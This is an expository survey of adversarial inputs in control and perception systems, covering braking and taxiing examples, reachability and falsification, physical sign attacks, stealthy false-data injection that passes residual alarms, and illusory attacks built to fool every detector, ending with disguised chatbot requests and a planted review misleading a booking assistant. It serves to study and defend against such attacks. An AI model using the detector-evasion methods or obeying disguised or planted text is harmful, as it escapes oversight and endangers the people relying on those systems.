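*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for failures. A system's function is what people intend it to do, and a failure occurs when the service it delivers departs from that function. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. An external fault can do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one take effect.

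Suppose stickers on a stop sign make a car's classifier label it a speed limit sign. The stickers are the external fault, and the classifier's sensitivity to them is the vulnerability. The wrong label is a failure of the classifier but only an error within the car. The car fails if it drives through the junction without stopping. Whether "the system" in the handbook's definition has failed therefore depends on whether that means the classifier or the car.

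Many errors never become failures. Redundancy may stop them, as when a stored map also shows the stop sign. An error may also disappear before it matters, for example if the next camera frame corrects the label before the car has to brake.

Avižienis and colleagues judge whether a system has failed by its intended function, not its written specification. A system can meet its specification and still do something its users find unacceptable, in which case the specification was wrong. People may notice such a failure only from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was a failure.

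The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to analysing the safety of complex systems, defines a hazard as a state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in the worst-case environment. If a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, that is a hazard even if the wind blows it away from the nearest city. By the same reasoning, a car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction has entered a dangerous state, although nobody gets hurt.

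Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing hazards with failures. Either can occur alone:

| | No dangerous state | Dangerous state |
|---|---|---|
| The system does its job | A car delivers its passenger on time | The car delivers its passenger on time after passing a cyclist with 10 cm to spare |
| The system fails | A delivery robot stops at a shadow and the parcel is late | A car drives through a stop sign |

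Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. The robot that stops at shadows may well be fail-safe. A fake shadow painted on the pavement would still be an adversarial input, but only because the handbook's definition includes failures as well as dangerous states.

A system can also reach a dangerous state while every part works as specified. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. The leg sensors used to detect touchdown also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. No component broke, but the lander as a whole failed by the standard of Avižienis and colleagues because it did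 not perform its function of landing safely. Although nobody sent the false signals, they fit the handbook's definition of an adversarial input.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, explains such accidents as a control problem. A controller, whether a person or a program, chooses actions using a model of the current state and updates that model from feedback. If the feedback is wrong, missing or late, the model no longer matches reality, and an action that would be appropriate if the model were correct may be dangerous.

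Her main example is the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect its hotspots, and the operators, who thought it was warming up too slowly, added more heat. Meanwhile, an automatic system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the exhaust, which also trapped the gas building up. The protective devices worked as designed until the pressure burst the reactor.

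### A car that brakes too late

The effect of a wrong reading often depends on how much room for error the system has. Take a car that travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m

The car starts braking when its sensor reads 45 m, so it normally stops 5 m before the obstacle. If the sensor overstates the distance by e metres, the car starts braking at a true distance of 45 − e metres. If e exceeds 5, the car hits the obstacle at √(400 − 10 × (45 − e)) metres per second.

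| Reading too long by | True distance when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 45 m | stops with 5 m to spare |
| 2 m | 43 m | stops with 3 m to spare |
| 4 m | 41 m | stops with 1 m to spare |
| 6 m | 39 m | collision at 3.2 m/s |
| 10 m | 35 m | collision at 7.1 m/s |

The sensor reports a number rather than a label, and the number is wrong in every row except the top one. The 5 m margin separates the harmless errors from the harmful ones.

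That margin depends on the whole situation. At 18 metres per second the car needs only 32.4 m to stop, so it could tolerate an error of up to 12.6 m. The 6 m error that caused a collision at 20 metres per second would not cause one at this speed.

Perturbations can also combine with ordinary bad luck. On a damp road, the car might brake at only 4.8 m/s² and need 41.7 m to stop. It still stops 3.3 m short of the obstacle if its distance reading is correct, but hits the obstacle at about 2.5 m/s if the reading is 4 m too long. Neither the damp road nor the false reading would have caused a collision alone.

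Whether an input is adversarial also depends on the safety requirement the engineer sets. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, use the example of an automatic braking system that must keep the car at least 2 m from any obstacle. Under that rule, the reading that is 4 m too long is adversarial because it leaves only 1 m.

If the sensor instead reads 20 m too short, the car brakes 65 m from the obstacle and stops 25 m before it. The car has not reached its destination, and the lorry behind may now be a danger to it.

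### Sequences of perturbations

So far the error has been constant, but an attacker may be able to falsify only some readings. Suppose the sensor reports every tenth of a second, during which the car travels 2 m, and the car keeps braking once it has started. An attacker who can add 6 m to a reading makes the sensor show 51 m when the true distance is 45 m. If the next reading is true, the car starts braking at 43 m and stops safely. Two false readings in a row delay braking to 41 m, which is still safe. Three in a row delay it to 39 m and cause a collision.

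None of the three readings is adversarial on its own, but the sequence is. The definition for a closed loop, in which a system's actions affect its later observations, therefore applies to sequences. Let sₜ be the true state at step t and g(sₜ) the observation that the sensors would normally report. The attacker adds δₜ. As in the state-adversarial model, the policy π acts on the altered observation, but the next state, given by f, depends on the true one:

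aₜ = π(g(sₜ) + δₜ), then sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

An engineer specifies a set U of unsafe states and a time limit T. A sequence of perturbations is adversarial if

‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε at every step, and sₜ is in U at some step t ≤ T

The same run without perturbations must also stay out of U. Otherwise, if a car's faulty brakes would take it into U anyway, every sequence of perturbations would count as adversarial, including one that changes nothing.

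In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) define a system as safe if no sequence of perception errors, combined with any allowed disturbance such as wind, takes it into the failure set before a time limit T. One adversarial sequence that does so is enough to refute a claim of safety. The definition doesn't cover failures after T, so a system could count as safe even if it drifts slowly and crashes a minute later.

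Choosing U is difficult. Many researchers test on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. A neural network, called TaxiNet in several studies, estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points, and a simple rule turns these estimates into steering. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) distinguishes the network's estimate from the aircraft's real state; the two match only if the network is perfect.

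Boeing required a taxiing aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). Other studies count only leaving the runway or taxiway as unsafe. A perturbation that pushes the aircraft 4 m sideways before it recovers therefore counts as adversarial under Boeing's rule but not under the looser one.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) adds a requirement that the controller guide the aircraft towards the centre. A list of forbidden positions can't express this, because an aircraft 3 m from the centreline may be on its way back or drifting further out. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a broader definition, in which an input is adversarial if it causes a system containing a machine learning model to violate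 a system-level specification. The specification can include rules about a whole journey, such as the requirement above.

### Working backwards from danger

Reachability analysis works backwards from the unsafe states U to find the states from which an attacker can force the system into U. In the braking example, a car that is 39 m away and not yet braking will crash whatever its sensor shows. At 41 m, an attacker with a budget of 6 m can make the sensor read 47 m, so the car drives on to 39 m. The attacker can prevent braking in the same way at 43 m and 45 m. Beyond 45 m, the car doesn't brake even without an attack. A budget of 6 m therefore makes every approach at this speed unsafe.

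With a budget of 4 m, an attacker can raise the reading at 41 m to at most 45 m. The car brakes in time, so the attacker can't cause a collision.

A computer does this for more complicated systems by giving each state a value. If l(s) is the distance from state s to the unsafe set, and zero or negative inside it, the calculation starts at the time limit and moves back one step at a time:

V_T(s) = l(s)

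V_t(s) = the smaller of l(s) and the lowest V_{t+1}(s′) that the attacker can reach

Here s′ is the next state, which depends on the perturbation. The value at the start is the smallest safety margin that any attack within the budget could leave. If it is positive, no sequence of perturbations within the budget leads to danger before the time limit. If it is zero or negative, the calculation also yields the perturbations that lead to danger.

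The calculation usually requires dividing the state space into a grid. With 100 divisions per variable, three variables give a million cells and six give a trillion. An image with thousands of pixels has far too many variables for this method, so Lin and colleagues leave images out of the calculation and assume that the estimated state equals the true state plus an error of limited size. This assumption is safe if the limit is large enough, but the analysis may then flag sequences of errors that no real image could produce.

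*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) uses reachability while the aircraft is moving. Its software uses each camera image to calculate a range that must contain the aircraft's true position and heading, given the largest perturbation allowed. If the planned steering could be unsafe for any state in that range, the software replaces it with the safest available command.

In the simulation, an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.021 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The attack pushed an unprotected aircraft past the edge of the runway, 10 m from the centreline, but the protected aircraft stayed on the runway. The protection required about 0.03 seconds of extra calculation per 0.1-second step on an ordinary desktop computer. However, the images had only 8 by 16 pixels, and the mathematical guarantee holds only if the attacker stays within the limit on pixel changes and the range of possible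 states stays fairly small.

Protection of this kind makes a system more cautious. A car that allowed for a 6 m error in its distance reading would have to start braking at a reading of 51 m, since the true distance might be 45 m. Without an attack, it would stop 11 m short of the obstacle instead of 5 m.

### Searching for a crash

Falsification has the narrower aim of finding one sequence that breaks the rule. It searches by running simulations, so it can work with a simulator whose inner workings nobody has modelled. Finding such a sequence proves that the system is unsafe in the simulator, but a failed search proves little because it may have missed one.

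In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tested a neural network controller for a taxiing aircraft that received one image a second. They first ran 400 simulations with unperturbed images, varying the clouds, time of day and starting position. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never much more than 1 m from the centreline.

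They then searched for sequences of image changes that would push the aircraft more than 10 m from the centreline. For each image, a verification tool calculated the change within the budget that altered the steering most, so the search only had to choose the direction and strength of the push. Choosing a value for each of 128 pixels at every step would have made the search enormous.

| Largest change per pixel | Result |
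|---|---|
| 0.020 | no failure found |
| 0.027 | no failure found |
| 0.028 | leaves the taxiway after 26 steps |
| 0.035 | leaves the taxiway after 21 steps |
| 0.040 | leaves the taxiway after 11 steps |

With a budget of 0.040, pushing the aircraft in one direction at every step was enough to carry it over the edge. At 0.035 it wasn't, but the search found an attack that steered the aircraft to the right and then sharply to the left, over the edge. An attack that made each steering command as wrong as possible in one direction would have missed this. When Julian and colleagues replaced the calculated changes with the best of 5,000 random ones at each step, with the same budget of 0.035, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m.

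The success of the 0.035 attack also depended on timing. It worked when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes, where the network was easier to fool. When the aircraft started from points that made it cross on a dash, it stayed on the taxiway under the same attack.

Rober and colleagues caused a failure with a perturbation budget of 0.021, smaller than the 0.027 at which Julian and colleagues found none. The results are compatible because the two aircraft used different steering rules and received images at different rates. The budget a closed loop can withstand depends on the whole loop, so we can learn little about it from a figure for the network alone.

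*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) looks for simulated camera images that, without added noise, make the controller steer the aircraft off the runway. The images vary with the aircraft's position, the time of day and the clouds. They satisfy the "dangerous state" part of the handbook's definition, but like the knocked-over stop sign, they may not count as adversarial, because the camera records the scene accurately.

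Dreossi and colleagues narrow the search in another way. They analyse the braking system twice, once as if its classifier were always right and once as if it were always wrong. Only situations that are safe in the former analysis and unsafe in the latter need a closer look. For the car at 20 metres per second, they would separate cases such as these:

| Situation | Classifier always right | Classifier always wrong | Search here? |
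|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car 60 m ahead | safe | collision | yes |
| Pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead | collision | collision | no |
| Parked car well off the road | safe | safe | no |

The narrower search found two instructive mistakes by the classifier Inception-v3. In one image, it misclassified a car too far away to be a hazard. In the other, the misclassified car was slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough to break the safety rule. A classifier benchmark would count the two mistakes equally. Dreossi and colleagues argue that researchers should look first for mistakes that violate the whole system's specification, which seems right for anyone deciding what to repair.

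### Stop signs in a complete driving system

If many errors never become failures, an attack that fools a classifier may have no effect on how a car drives. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), using stop signs covered in patches designed to hide them from object detectors. Across five combinations of attack and detector from earlier research, the attacks hid the sign in an average of about 45% of video frames.

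They printed full-size signs, filmed them along the direction of travel from 45 m to 4 m away, and measured how often each detector missed them at each distance. They then put these rates into a driving simulator with the other parts of a self-driving system, such as object tracking, route planning and braking. In ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, the car never ran a stop sign.

Object tracking explains much of this. A tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it for a set number of frames in a row. Wang and colleagues later compared settings of 5, 6 and 40 frames. If an attack hides a sign in 60% of frames, independently of one another, the chance of hiding it in six given frames in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. For 40 frames, it is about one in a billion. At 98%, the chances rise to 89% and 45%. But neighbouring frames look alike, so misses probably come in clusters,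 and the simulation may have understated the danger.

Most of the attacks succeeded when the sign was far away and small, but the detector usually recognised the sign by the time the car had to start braking. In one case, a car at 30 miles per hour needed about 15 m to stop, and the detector still recognised the altered sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 m.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned three of the attacks to focus on the critical distances, which run from the farthest point where a detector normally sees the sign to the last point where the car can still stop.

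| Detector | Sign missed, all distances | Sign missed, critical distances | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71% → 88% | 33% → 85% | 0% → 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 53% → 70% | 34% → 66% | 0% → 70% |
| YOLO v5 | 41% → 62% | 27% → 57% | 0% → 63% |

The last column averages over the speeds at which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. For YOLO v2, the only such speed was 25 miles per hour, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the redesign raised the overall miss rate by only about 20 percentage points but turned attacks that never caused a violation into ones that usually did. The original attacks therefore failed because of where they hid the sign, so their failure was poor evidence that the driving system was safe.

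Braking strength also affected the outcome. In a further test with YOLO v5 at 35 miles per hour, Wang and colleagues used a tracker that drops a sign after six missed frames. With the same detector, the original attack caused violations in 20% of runs when the car braked at 3.4 m/s² and in none when it braked at 6 m/s². From that speed, the car needs 36 m to stop with the weaker braking and 20 m with the stronger.

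Pedestrians were less well protected than stop signs. Wang and colleagues also simulated a T-shirt that earlier researchers had designed to hide its wearer from detectors. Even without a redesign, it led to collisions:

| Speed | YOLO v2 | YOLO v3 | YOLO v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 mph | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 35 mph | 100% | 80% | 60% |

The collision rate rose with speed for every detector until it reached 100%, as the braking example would suggest. The redesign raised the average collision rate across the nine cells from 47% to 82%. Each cell covers only ten simulator runs, so the individual percentages are rough.

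### Real roads and robots

Tests on real vehicles are rarer. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Lab, a security research group in China, put small stickers on a road, and a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system steered towards the oncoming lane. The demonstration does not show how often altered markings would have this effect.

The sticker attack also raises the question of whether the driver is part of the system. Autopilot requires a driver who is ready to take over. If the driver grabs the wheel in time, the software has failed, but the car and driver together may never reach an unsafe state. If U includes crossing the centre line, the stickers are adversarial even when the driver reacts quickly. If U includes only collisions, the driver's reaction time matters, so the stickers could be adversarial for a tired driver but harmless for an alert one.

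Robots that run on vision-language-action models show why an unsafe set is useful when there are no labels. Such a model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the knife in the drawer", and outputs movements. Counting how often the robot fails its task doesn't measure how dangerous an attack is, because a robot arm can fail safely by freezing, or swing the knife past somebody's face and still put it in the drawer. To count the swing as a successful attack, an engineer has to specify a rule in advance, for instance that the arm must never move a blade within half a metre of a person.

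There is still much less evidence about complete systems than about classifiers. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (Radanliev, Santos and Maple, 2026) argues that robustness emerges from an agent's interaction with its environment over time and is not a fixed property of a model. However, the researchers tested attacks on only two image classifiers, one picture at a time. In one database of research papers, they found 973 records on adversarial attacks on AI in general and 101 on attacks on AI agents.

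## Changes that the system itself cannot detect

According to the handbook's definition, a perturbation is sometimes imperceptible to the system as well as to people. In a power grid or an automated warehouse, nobody may be watching the sensor readings, so an attacker has to get past automatic checks instead. Engineers call an attack stealthy if it doesn't set off the system's alarms.

The handbook doesn't explain how a system could notice a perturbation. Read loosely, the remark about undetectable changes covers almost every attack on a classifier, since the network that mistook a panda for a gibbon had no way to report that anything was wrong. The remark is more useful for systems that have some means of detecting attacks. *Adversarial Attack* recommends adding software that looks for adversarial examples while the system is running, which it calls runtime detection. Whether the system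 can detect a particular perturbation depends on what that software checks.

Whether an input counts as adversarial can also depend on whether it sets off an alarm. Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, point out that a large enough disturbance could do any amount of damage to a control system, but that the operator may detect it and change the control policy or shut the system down. If the operator acts in time, the disturbance never leads to a dangerous state. It may still make the system fail, because a factory that has shut down produces nothing. Someone who wants to stop production could set off the alarm on purpose.

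### Checking readings against one another

A common check compares sensors that should agree. Suppose three thermometers in a wine cellar all read 10 degrees. The control program averages the readings to estimate the temperature, then subtracts this estimate from each reading to get the residuals. It raises an alarm if the l-2 norm of the residuals exceeds a threshold, here 3.

| Change | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Norm | Alarm |
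|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| Add 6 to one | 16, 10, 10 | 12 | 4, −2, −2 | 4.9 | yes |
| Add 2 to each | 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| Add 20 to each | 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no |

Adding 6 to one reading and adding 2 to all three produce the same wrong estimate, but only the first sets off the alarm. The residuals measure how much the thermometers disagree, so a change has to be spread over all three to stay hidden. A hidden change can be large. Adding 20 to each reading is a larger change than adding 6 to one under every common norm, but the test does not detect it.

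Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, found this weakness in the software that monitors power grids. A control centre estimates the state of the grid from its meters. In the simplified model that they studied, the readings are

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the state and e is the meters' errors. Each row of H describes how one reading depends on the state. The software chooses the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, and raises an alarm if

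‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

Engineers set the threshold τ according to how many false alarms they will accept.

Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimate by c. She adds a = Hc to the readings, and the estimate becomes x̂ + c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This equals the old residual whatever the size of c, so the false readings pass whenever the true ones would have. In the wine cellar, H is a column of three 1s, and c = 2 adds 2 to every reading.

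The attacker often needs to alter only some of the meters. Suppose meters on two power lines read 10 and 20 megawatts, and a third meter, where the lines join, reads 30. To make the first line appear to carry 15 megawatts, the attacker changes the first meter to 15 and the third to 35. The readings still add up, so the second meter can stay as it is. In simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter usually had to alter only ten to introduce a chosen error into one part of the estimate.

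A longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), proves that with m meters and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always construct a hidden attack. In the power line example, that is two of the three meters, and in the cellar example, it is all three thermometers.

The 2011 paper also shows how to exploit the errors that the alarm tolerates. In the cellar, an attacker could add 2 to every reading and another 3 to one of them. The readings become 15, 12 and 12, and the estimate rises to 13. The residuals of 2, −1 and −1 have a norm of 2.4, still below the threshold.

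These attacks are hard to carry out because the attacker has to know the current layout of the grid, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and tamper with meters that are often in guarded places. Attacks based on the simplified model may also have a limited effect on large grids, where the model is less accurate. Liu, Ning and Reiter add that experienced operators may notice something odd that the software misses.

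The same idea works against other alarms. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) describes a transformation of sensor data that leaves a standard anomaly score unchanged for any data. An attacker can calculate it in advance and apply it to each measurement as it arrives. This is data poisoning rather than an adversarial input, because the altered data are used to design the controller. In one example, the anomaly score stayed close to zero, but a controller designed from the altered data would, in the long run, multiply small disturbances by up to about 2.7 at each step.

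### Stealth against every possible detector

The attack on the wine cellar gets past one test, but a program that compared each reading with the previous one could easily catch it. Such a program would raise an alarm if the temperature jumped from 10 to 30 degrees within a minute. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) notes that researchers usually define stealthy attacks relative to one type of detector, and that a different type may detect them.

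Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, use a definition that covers every possible detector. They call an attack ε-stealthy if, for every detector and at every moment,

alarm rate under attack − false-alarm rate ≤ ε

Here ε is the difference between two probabilities, not the perturbation budget. If ε is zero, the attack is strictly stealthy, and no detector does better than raising alarms at random. The formula compares the same two rates as the studies of human viewers, but for a detector instead of a person.

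Khazraei and colleagues prove that a strictly stealthy attack must leave the probability distribution of the readings exactly as it was. Individual readings may be completely wrong, provided that every sequence of readings is as likely as it would be without an attack. For ε-stealth, it is enough that

KL ≤ log(1 / (1 − ε²))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 0.01.

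The definition has to hold at every moment because small differences add up. Suppose a thermometer's random errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree, and an attacker adds 0.25 degrees to every reading. With one reading, even the best possible detector raises an alarm only 10 percentage points more often during an attack than without one. With 100 independent readings, the gap can reach 79 points, because averaging removes most of the random error but leaves the extra 0.25 degrees. Khazraei and colleagues criticise an older definition for letting the divergence keep growing, because a detector may eventually catch an attack that meets that definition.

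However, an alarm does not help if it comes too late. In the braking example, three false readings in a row, or 0.3 seconds of data, made a collision unavoidable.

Zhou and Hu model an attacker who weighs the damage an attack does against how easily it can be detected. Their detector compares the readings with the system's own predictions over the whole run and calculates how much more likely the differences would be under an attack than without one. This uses more information than the usual test, which uses only the size of the differences. In their experiments, attacks designed to balance damage and stealth did so better than simpler attacks.

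### A false position that grows

Khazraei and colleagues also describe an attack that starts with a tiny error that grows. Suppose a motor keeps a pole upright by correcting whatever lean a sensor reports. Without the motor, any small lean would double at every step. An attacker subtracts 0.01 degrees from the first reading and doubles the amount subtracted at every step.

| Step | True lean | Amount subtracted | Sensor reading |
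|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.01° | −0.01° |
| 1 | 0.02° | 0.02° | 0° |
| 2 | 0.04° | 0.04° | 0° |
| 5 | 0.32° | 0.32° | 0° |
| 10 | 10.24° | 10.24° | 0° |

The motor reacts to the first reading by pushing the pole slightly off balance. From then on, the attacker subtracts the pole's true lean from each reading, so the sensor reports a balanced pole while the real one falls. Only the first reading is unusual, and the sensor's ordinary noise would easily hide its error of 0.01 degrees.

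A budget of 1 degree would rule out this attack from step 7 onwards. Khazraei and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the sensors has no reason to keep to such a limit, because the perturbation in such stealthy attacks should grow gradually.

The attack works only if the system is unstable on its own. If the lean halved at every step without the motor, the error would shrink too, and the attack would fade. Khazraei and colleagues found that the more unstable the system, the sooner the attack does damage. They also found that a controller that corrects errors quickly, as engineers usually want, makes the attack easier to hide, because it soon brings the false readings back to normal.

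In one set of simulations, a controller used camera images and a heading measurement to keep a car in its lane at 25 metres per second. The attack shifted the images sideways and altered the heading to match, which pushed the car to one side of the road or the other, depending on the direction of the initial error. Over 1,000 runs, two standard alarms with a false-alarm rate of 5% went off no more often during the attack than before it. The attacker had to know how the car moves and control both sensors. An unaltered heading measurement might have contradicted the shifted images.

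### Illusory attacks

Small changes to sensor readings can reveal an attack if they make the readings inconsistent with one another. Suppose a ball rolls at a steady speed past the 1, 2, 3 and 4 metre marks. If an attacker alters each position by 0.3 metres, the sensor might report 1.3, 1.7, 3.3 and 3.7. The ball now seems to move 0.4 metres, then 1.6, then 0.4, which no rolling ball would do. If the sensor instead reports 11, 12, 13 and 14, every reading is wrong by 10 metres, but the readings are still consistent with a ball rolling at a steady speed.

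Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, turn this into a definition. An ε-illusory attack reduces the system's reward as far as possible while

KL(normal sequences ‖ sequences under attack) ≤ ε

Each sequence contains all the system's observations and actions in a run. If the divergence is zero, the attack is a perfect illusory attack, and the system can't detect it from its own records.

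The paper's simplest example has two starting states, A and B, and B is twice as common. In 300 runs, about 100 start in A and 200 in B. An attacker who always reported the wrong state would show A 200 times and B 100 times, and the change in frequency would eventually reveal the attack. A perfect illusory attack reports B in all 100 of the A runs and A in 100 of the B runs. The system still sees 100 As and 200 Bs, but these observations are correct in only a third of the runs. Avoiding detection makes the attack slightly less damaging. The system's expected reward is 1 without an attack, 0 if the attacker always lies and 1/6 under the perfect illusory attack.

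For moving systems, Franzmeyer and colleagues built perfect illusory attacks by replacing the real system with an imaginary one. If a pole starts with a lean of two degrees to the left, the attacker reports two degrees to the right. The controller cannot detect the false report, because the pole is equally likely to start on either side. A simulator then calculates how the imaginary pole would respond to each of the controller's actions. The real pole falls because the controller is balancing the imaginary one.

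### Tests with software and with people

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested these attacks on four simulated systems, each with an alarm trained on normal runs that had a false-alarm rate of about 3%. They compared perfect illusory attacks, illusory attacks that a program learned by trial and error, and Zhang and colleagues' attack, which limits each change but does not enforce consistency over time. The budgets are on a scale where the largest normal reading is 1. The table gives the share of runs in which the alarm went off.

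| System | Zhang and colleagues, budget 0.05 | Zhang and colleagues, budget 0.2 | Learned illusory, budget 0.2 | Perfect illusory, budget 1 | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 76.3% | 100% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| CartPole (a pole on a cart) | 80.5% | 100% | 3.7% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Hopper | 87.4% | 95.6% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 2.8% |

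The alarm caught most of the attacks with the smallest budget and almost none with the largest. A small budget therefore does not reliably indicate that an attack will escape an alarm that considers the whole sequence.

Staying hidden weakened the perfect illusory attack only slightly in CartPole but greatly in Hopper. In CartPole, the average score fell from 500 to 9 under Zhang and colleagues' attack at the 0.2 budget, to 11 under the learned illusory attack and to 30 under the perfect one. In Hopper, the perfect illusory attack lowered the score only from 958 to 679, while Zhang and colleagues' attack lowered it to −762.

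The researchers adjusted the learned attacks to the sensitivity of this particular alarm, so a better alarm might catch them. The 0% alarm rate for HalfCheetah could also make an operator suspicious if they knew that normal runs set off the alarm 3.1% of the time. At that rate, the chance of 100 normal runs without a false alarm is only about 4%.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed ten graduate students short clips of Pendulum and CartPole. The students first watched a normal video, then said whether each clip showed the same system. They answered "no" for 81.4% of the clips with Zhang and colleagues' attack, 32.4% of those with a learned illusory attack and 34.2% of those with no attack. The sensitivity formula used for the picture studies gives about 1.3 for Zhang and colleagues' attack and almost 0 for the illusory one.

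This is weak evidence that people can't detect illusory attacks. Only ten students took part, and the CartPole clips were only ten frames long. The near-perfect match also combines two opposite differences. The students were more suspicious of the illusory clips than of normal ones for the pendulum (37.0% against 31.5%), but less suspicious for CartPole (27.7% against 37.0%).

### Consistent pictures and steady rewards

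Sun and colleagues say that illusory attacks don't scale to camera images, and propose two conditions that are easier to approximate. An altered image is "history-aligned" if it could have followed from what the system observed before it. A series of images is "trajectory-faithful" if it stays close to the true scene. Their fake images, in which the car has already passed the crossing, are history-aligned, but satellite positioning could reveal that the car hasn't reached it yet. Removing only the pedestrian keeps the rest of the scene accurate, so checking the car's position would not expose the change.

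Even these conditions are impractical to check exactly. Sun and colleagues instead used measures of image similarity and the error of a trained anomaly detector, and their attacks scored better on these measures than earlier attacks did. The scores support the claim that the images are more plausible, but they don't show that every detector would miss them.

*CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that predict future images, uses a simplified illusory attack for comparison. This attack is penalised for each altered frame according to the frame's distance from a prediction of the unaltered one. This is a weaker requirement than the original definition, because small deviations in every frame may still add up over a run.

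Some attacks, such as Liu and colleagues' maximum-reward attack on safe reinforcement learning, keep the reward steady. They are stealthy in an even weaker sense, because a check that covers more than the reward may flag the altered readings.

### People and automatic checks

Since people and automatic checks look for different things, either can miss what the other catches:

| | The system's check raises an alarm | The system's check finds nothing |
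|---|---|---|
| **People notice** | Pendulum readings altered by up to 0.2 without regard to physics, which students called different 96% of the time and the alarm caught every time | All three thermometers in the cellar raised by 20 degrees, which the residual test misses but anyone who walks in can feel is wrong |
| **People don't notice** | A zero-width space inside a word, which a program that lists character codes finds at once | Pendulum readings from an illusory attack, which students and the alarm flagged about as often as normal ones |

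Whether a change can be detected depends on which checks are made, such as comparing the readings in the cellar with previous ones, and on what someone observes. The students watched the pendulum as the controller observed it, but anyone standing next to the real pendulum could have seen that it was moving differently.

The statistical definitions have the same limit, because "every possible detector" includes only detectors that receive the altered readings. A sensor that the attacker can't reach may therefore expose an attack that no analysis of the other sensors could reveal. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that software alone may not be enough, and recommend making the sensors and their connections harder to tamper with.

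## Whether the definition fits language models and AI agents

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, reads text and writes a reply. An AI agent adds software that acts on what the model writes, for example by sending an email or running a command. Either can go wrong because of something it reads, so the handbook's definition should cover both. But to apply it, someone first has to decide what counts as a perturbation of a message and what counts as a failed reply.

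### Messages and replies

Someone who types a message to a chatbot has usually written only one version, so there is no original to compare it with. If a chatbot refuses a blunt request for dangerous instructions but answers a disguised version, a researcher can treat the blunt request as the original x and the disguised one as x′. Another researcher might pick a different x, which would change the size of the perturbation.

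The size of an edit to text is a poor guide to whether the correct response changes. Changing "Pay Ann £100" to "Pay Ann £1000" adds one character, but an assistant should then send ten times as much money. A polite rewording could replace nearly every word of the first message without changing the payment. Tramèr and colleagues had to allow fairly large changes to images to alter which digit people saw, whereas a one-character edit to text can change the correct response.

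Replies are harder to judge than labels because a report, for instance, has countless good summaries. The prediction-change definition fails at once. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message sent twice can get two different replies, and every message would count as adversarial. The error-region definition still works if a set of acceptable replies, A(x′), takes the place of the single correct label:

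h(x′) is not in A(x′)

For a classifier, A(x′) contains only c(x′), and nothing has changed. For a chatbot, somebody has to decide what belongs in the set.

People may disagree about whether a system has failed. Suppose a hotel chain runs a booking assistant on a model that another company developed. The developer forbids help with crimes, the chain wants to fill its rooms, and the guest wants the cheapest room available. If a guest talks the assistant into naming a cheaper rival, it has failed by the chain's standard but not by the guest's. If a planted review makes it recommend a filthy hotel, it has failed by everyone's standard except the reviewer's. The handbook's phrase "makes the system fail" doesn't specify whose standard applies. Vassilev and colleagues write of a system that misperforms "against its intended objectives", which doesn't specify whose objectives count.

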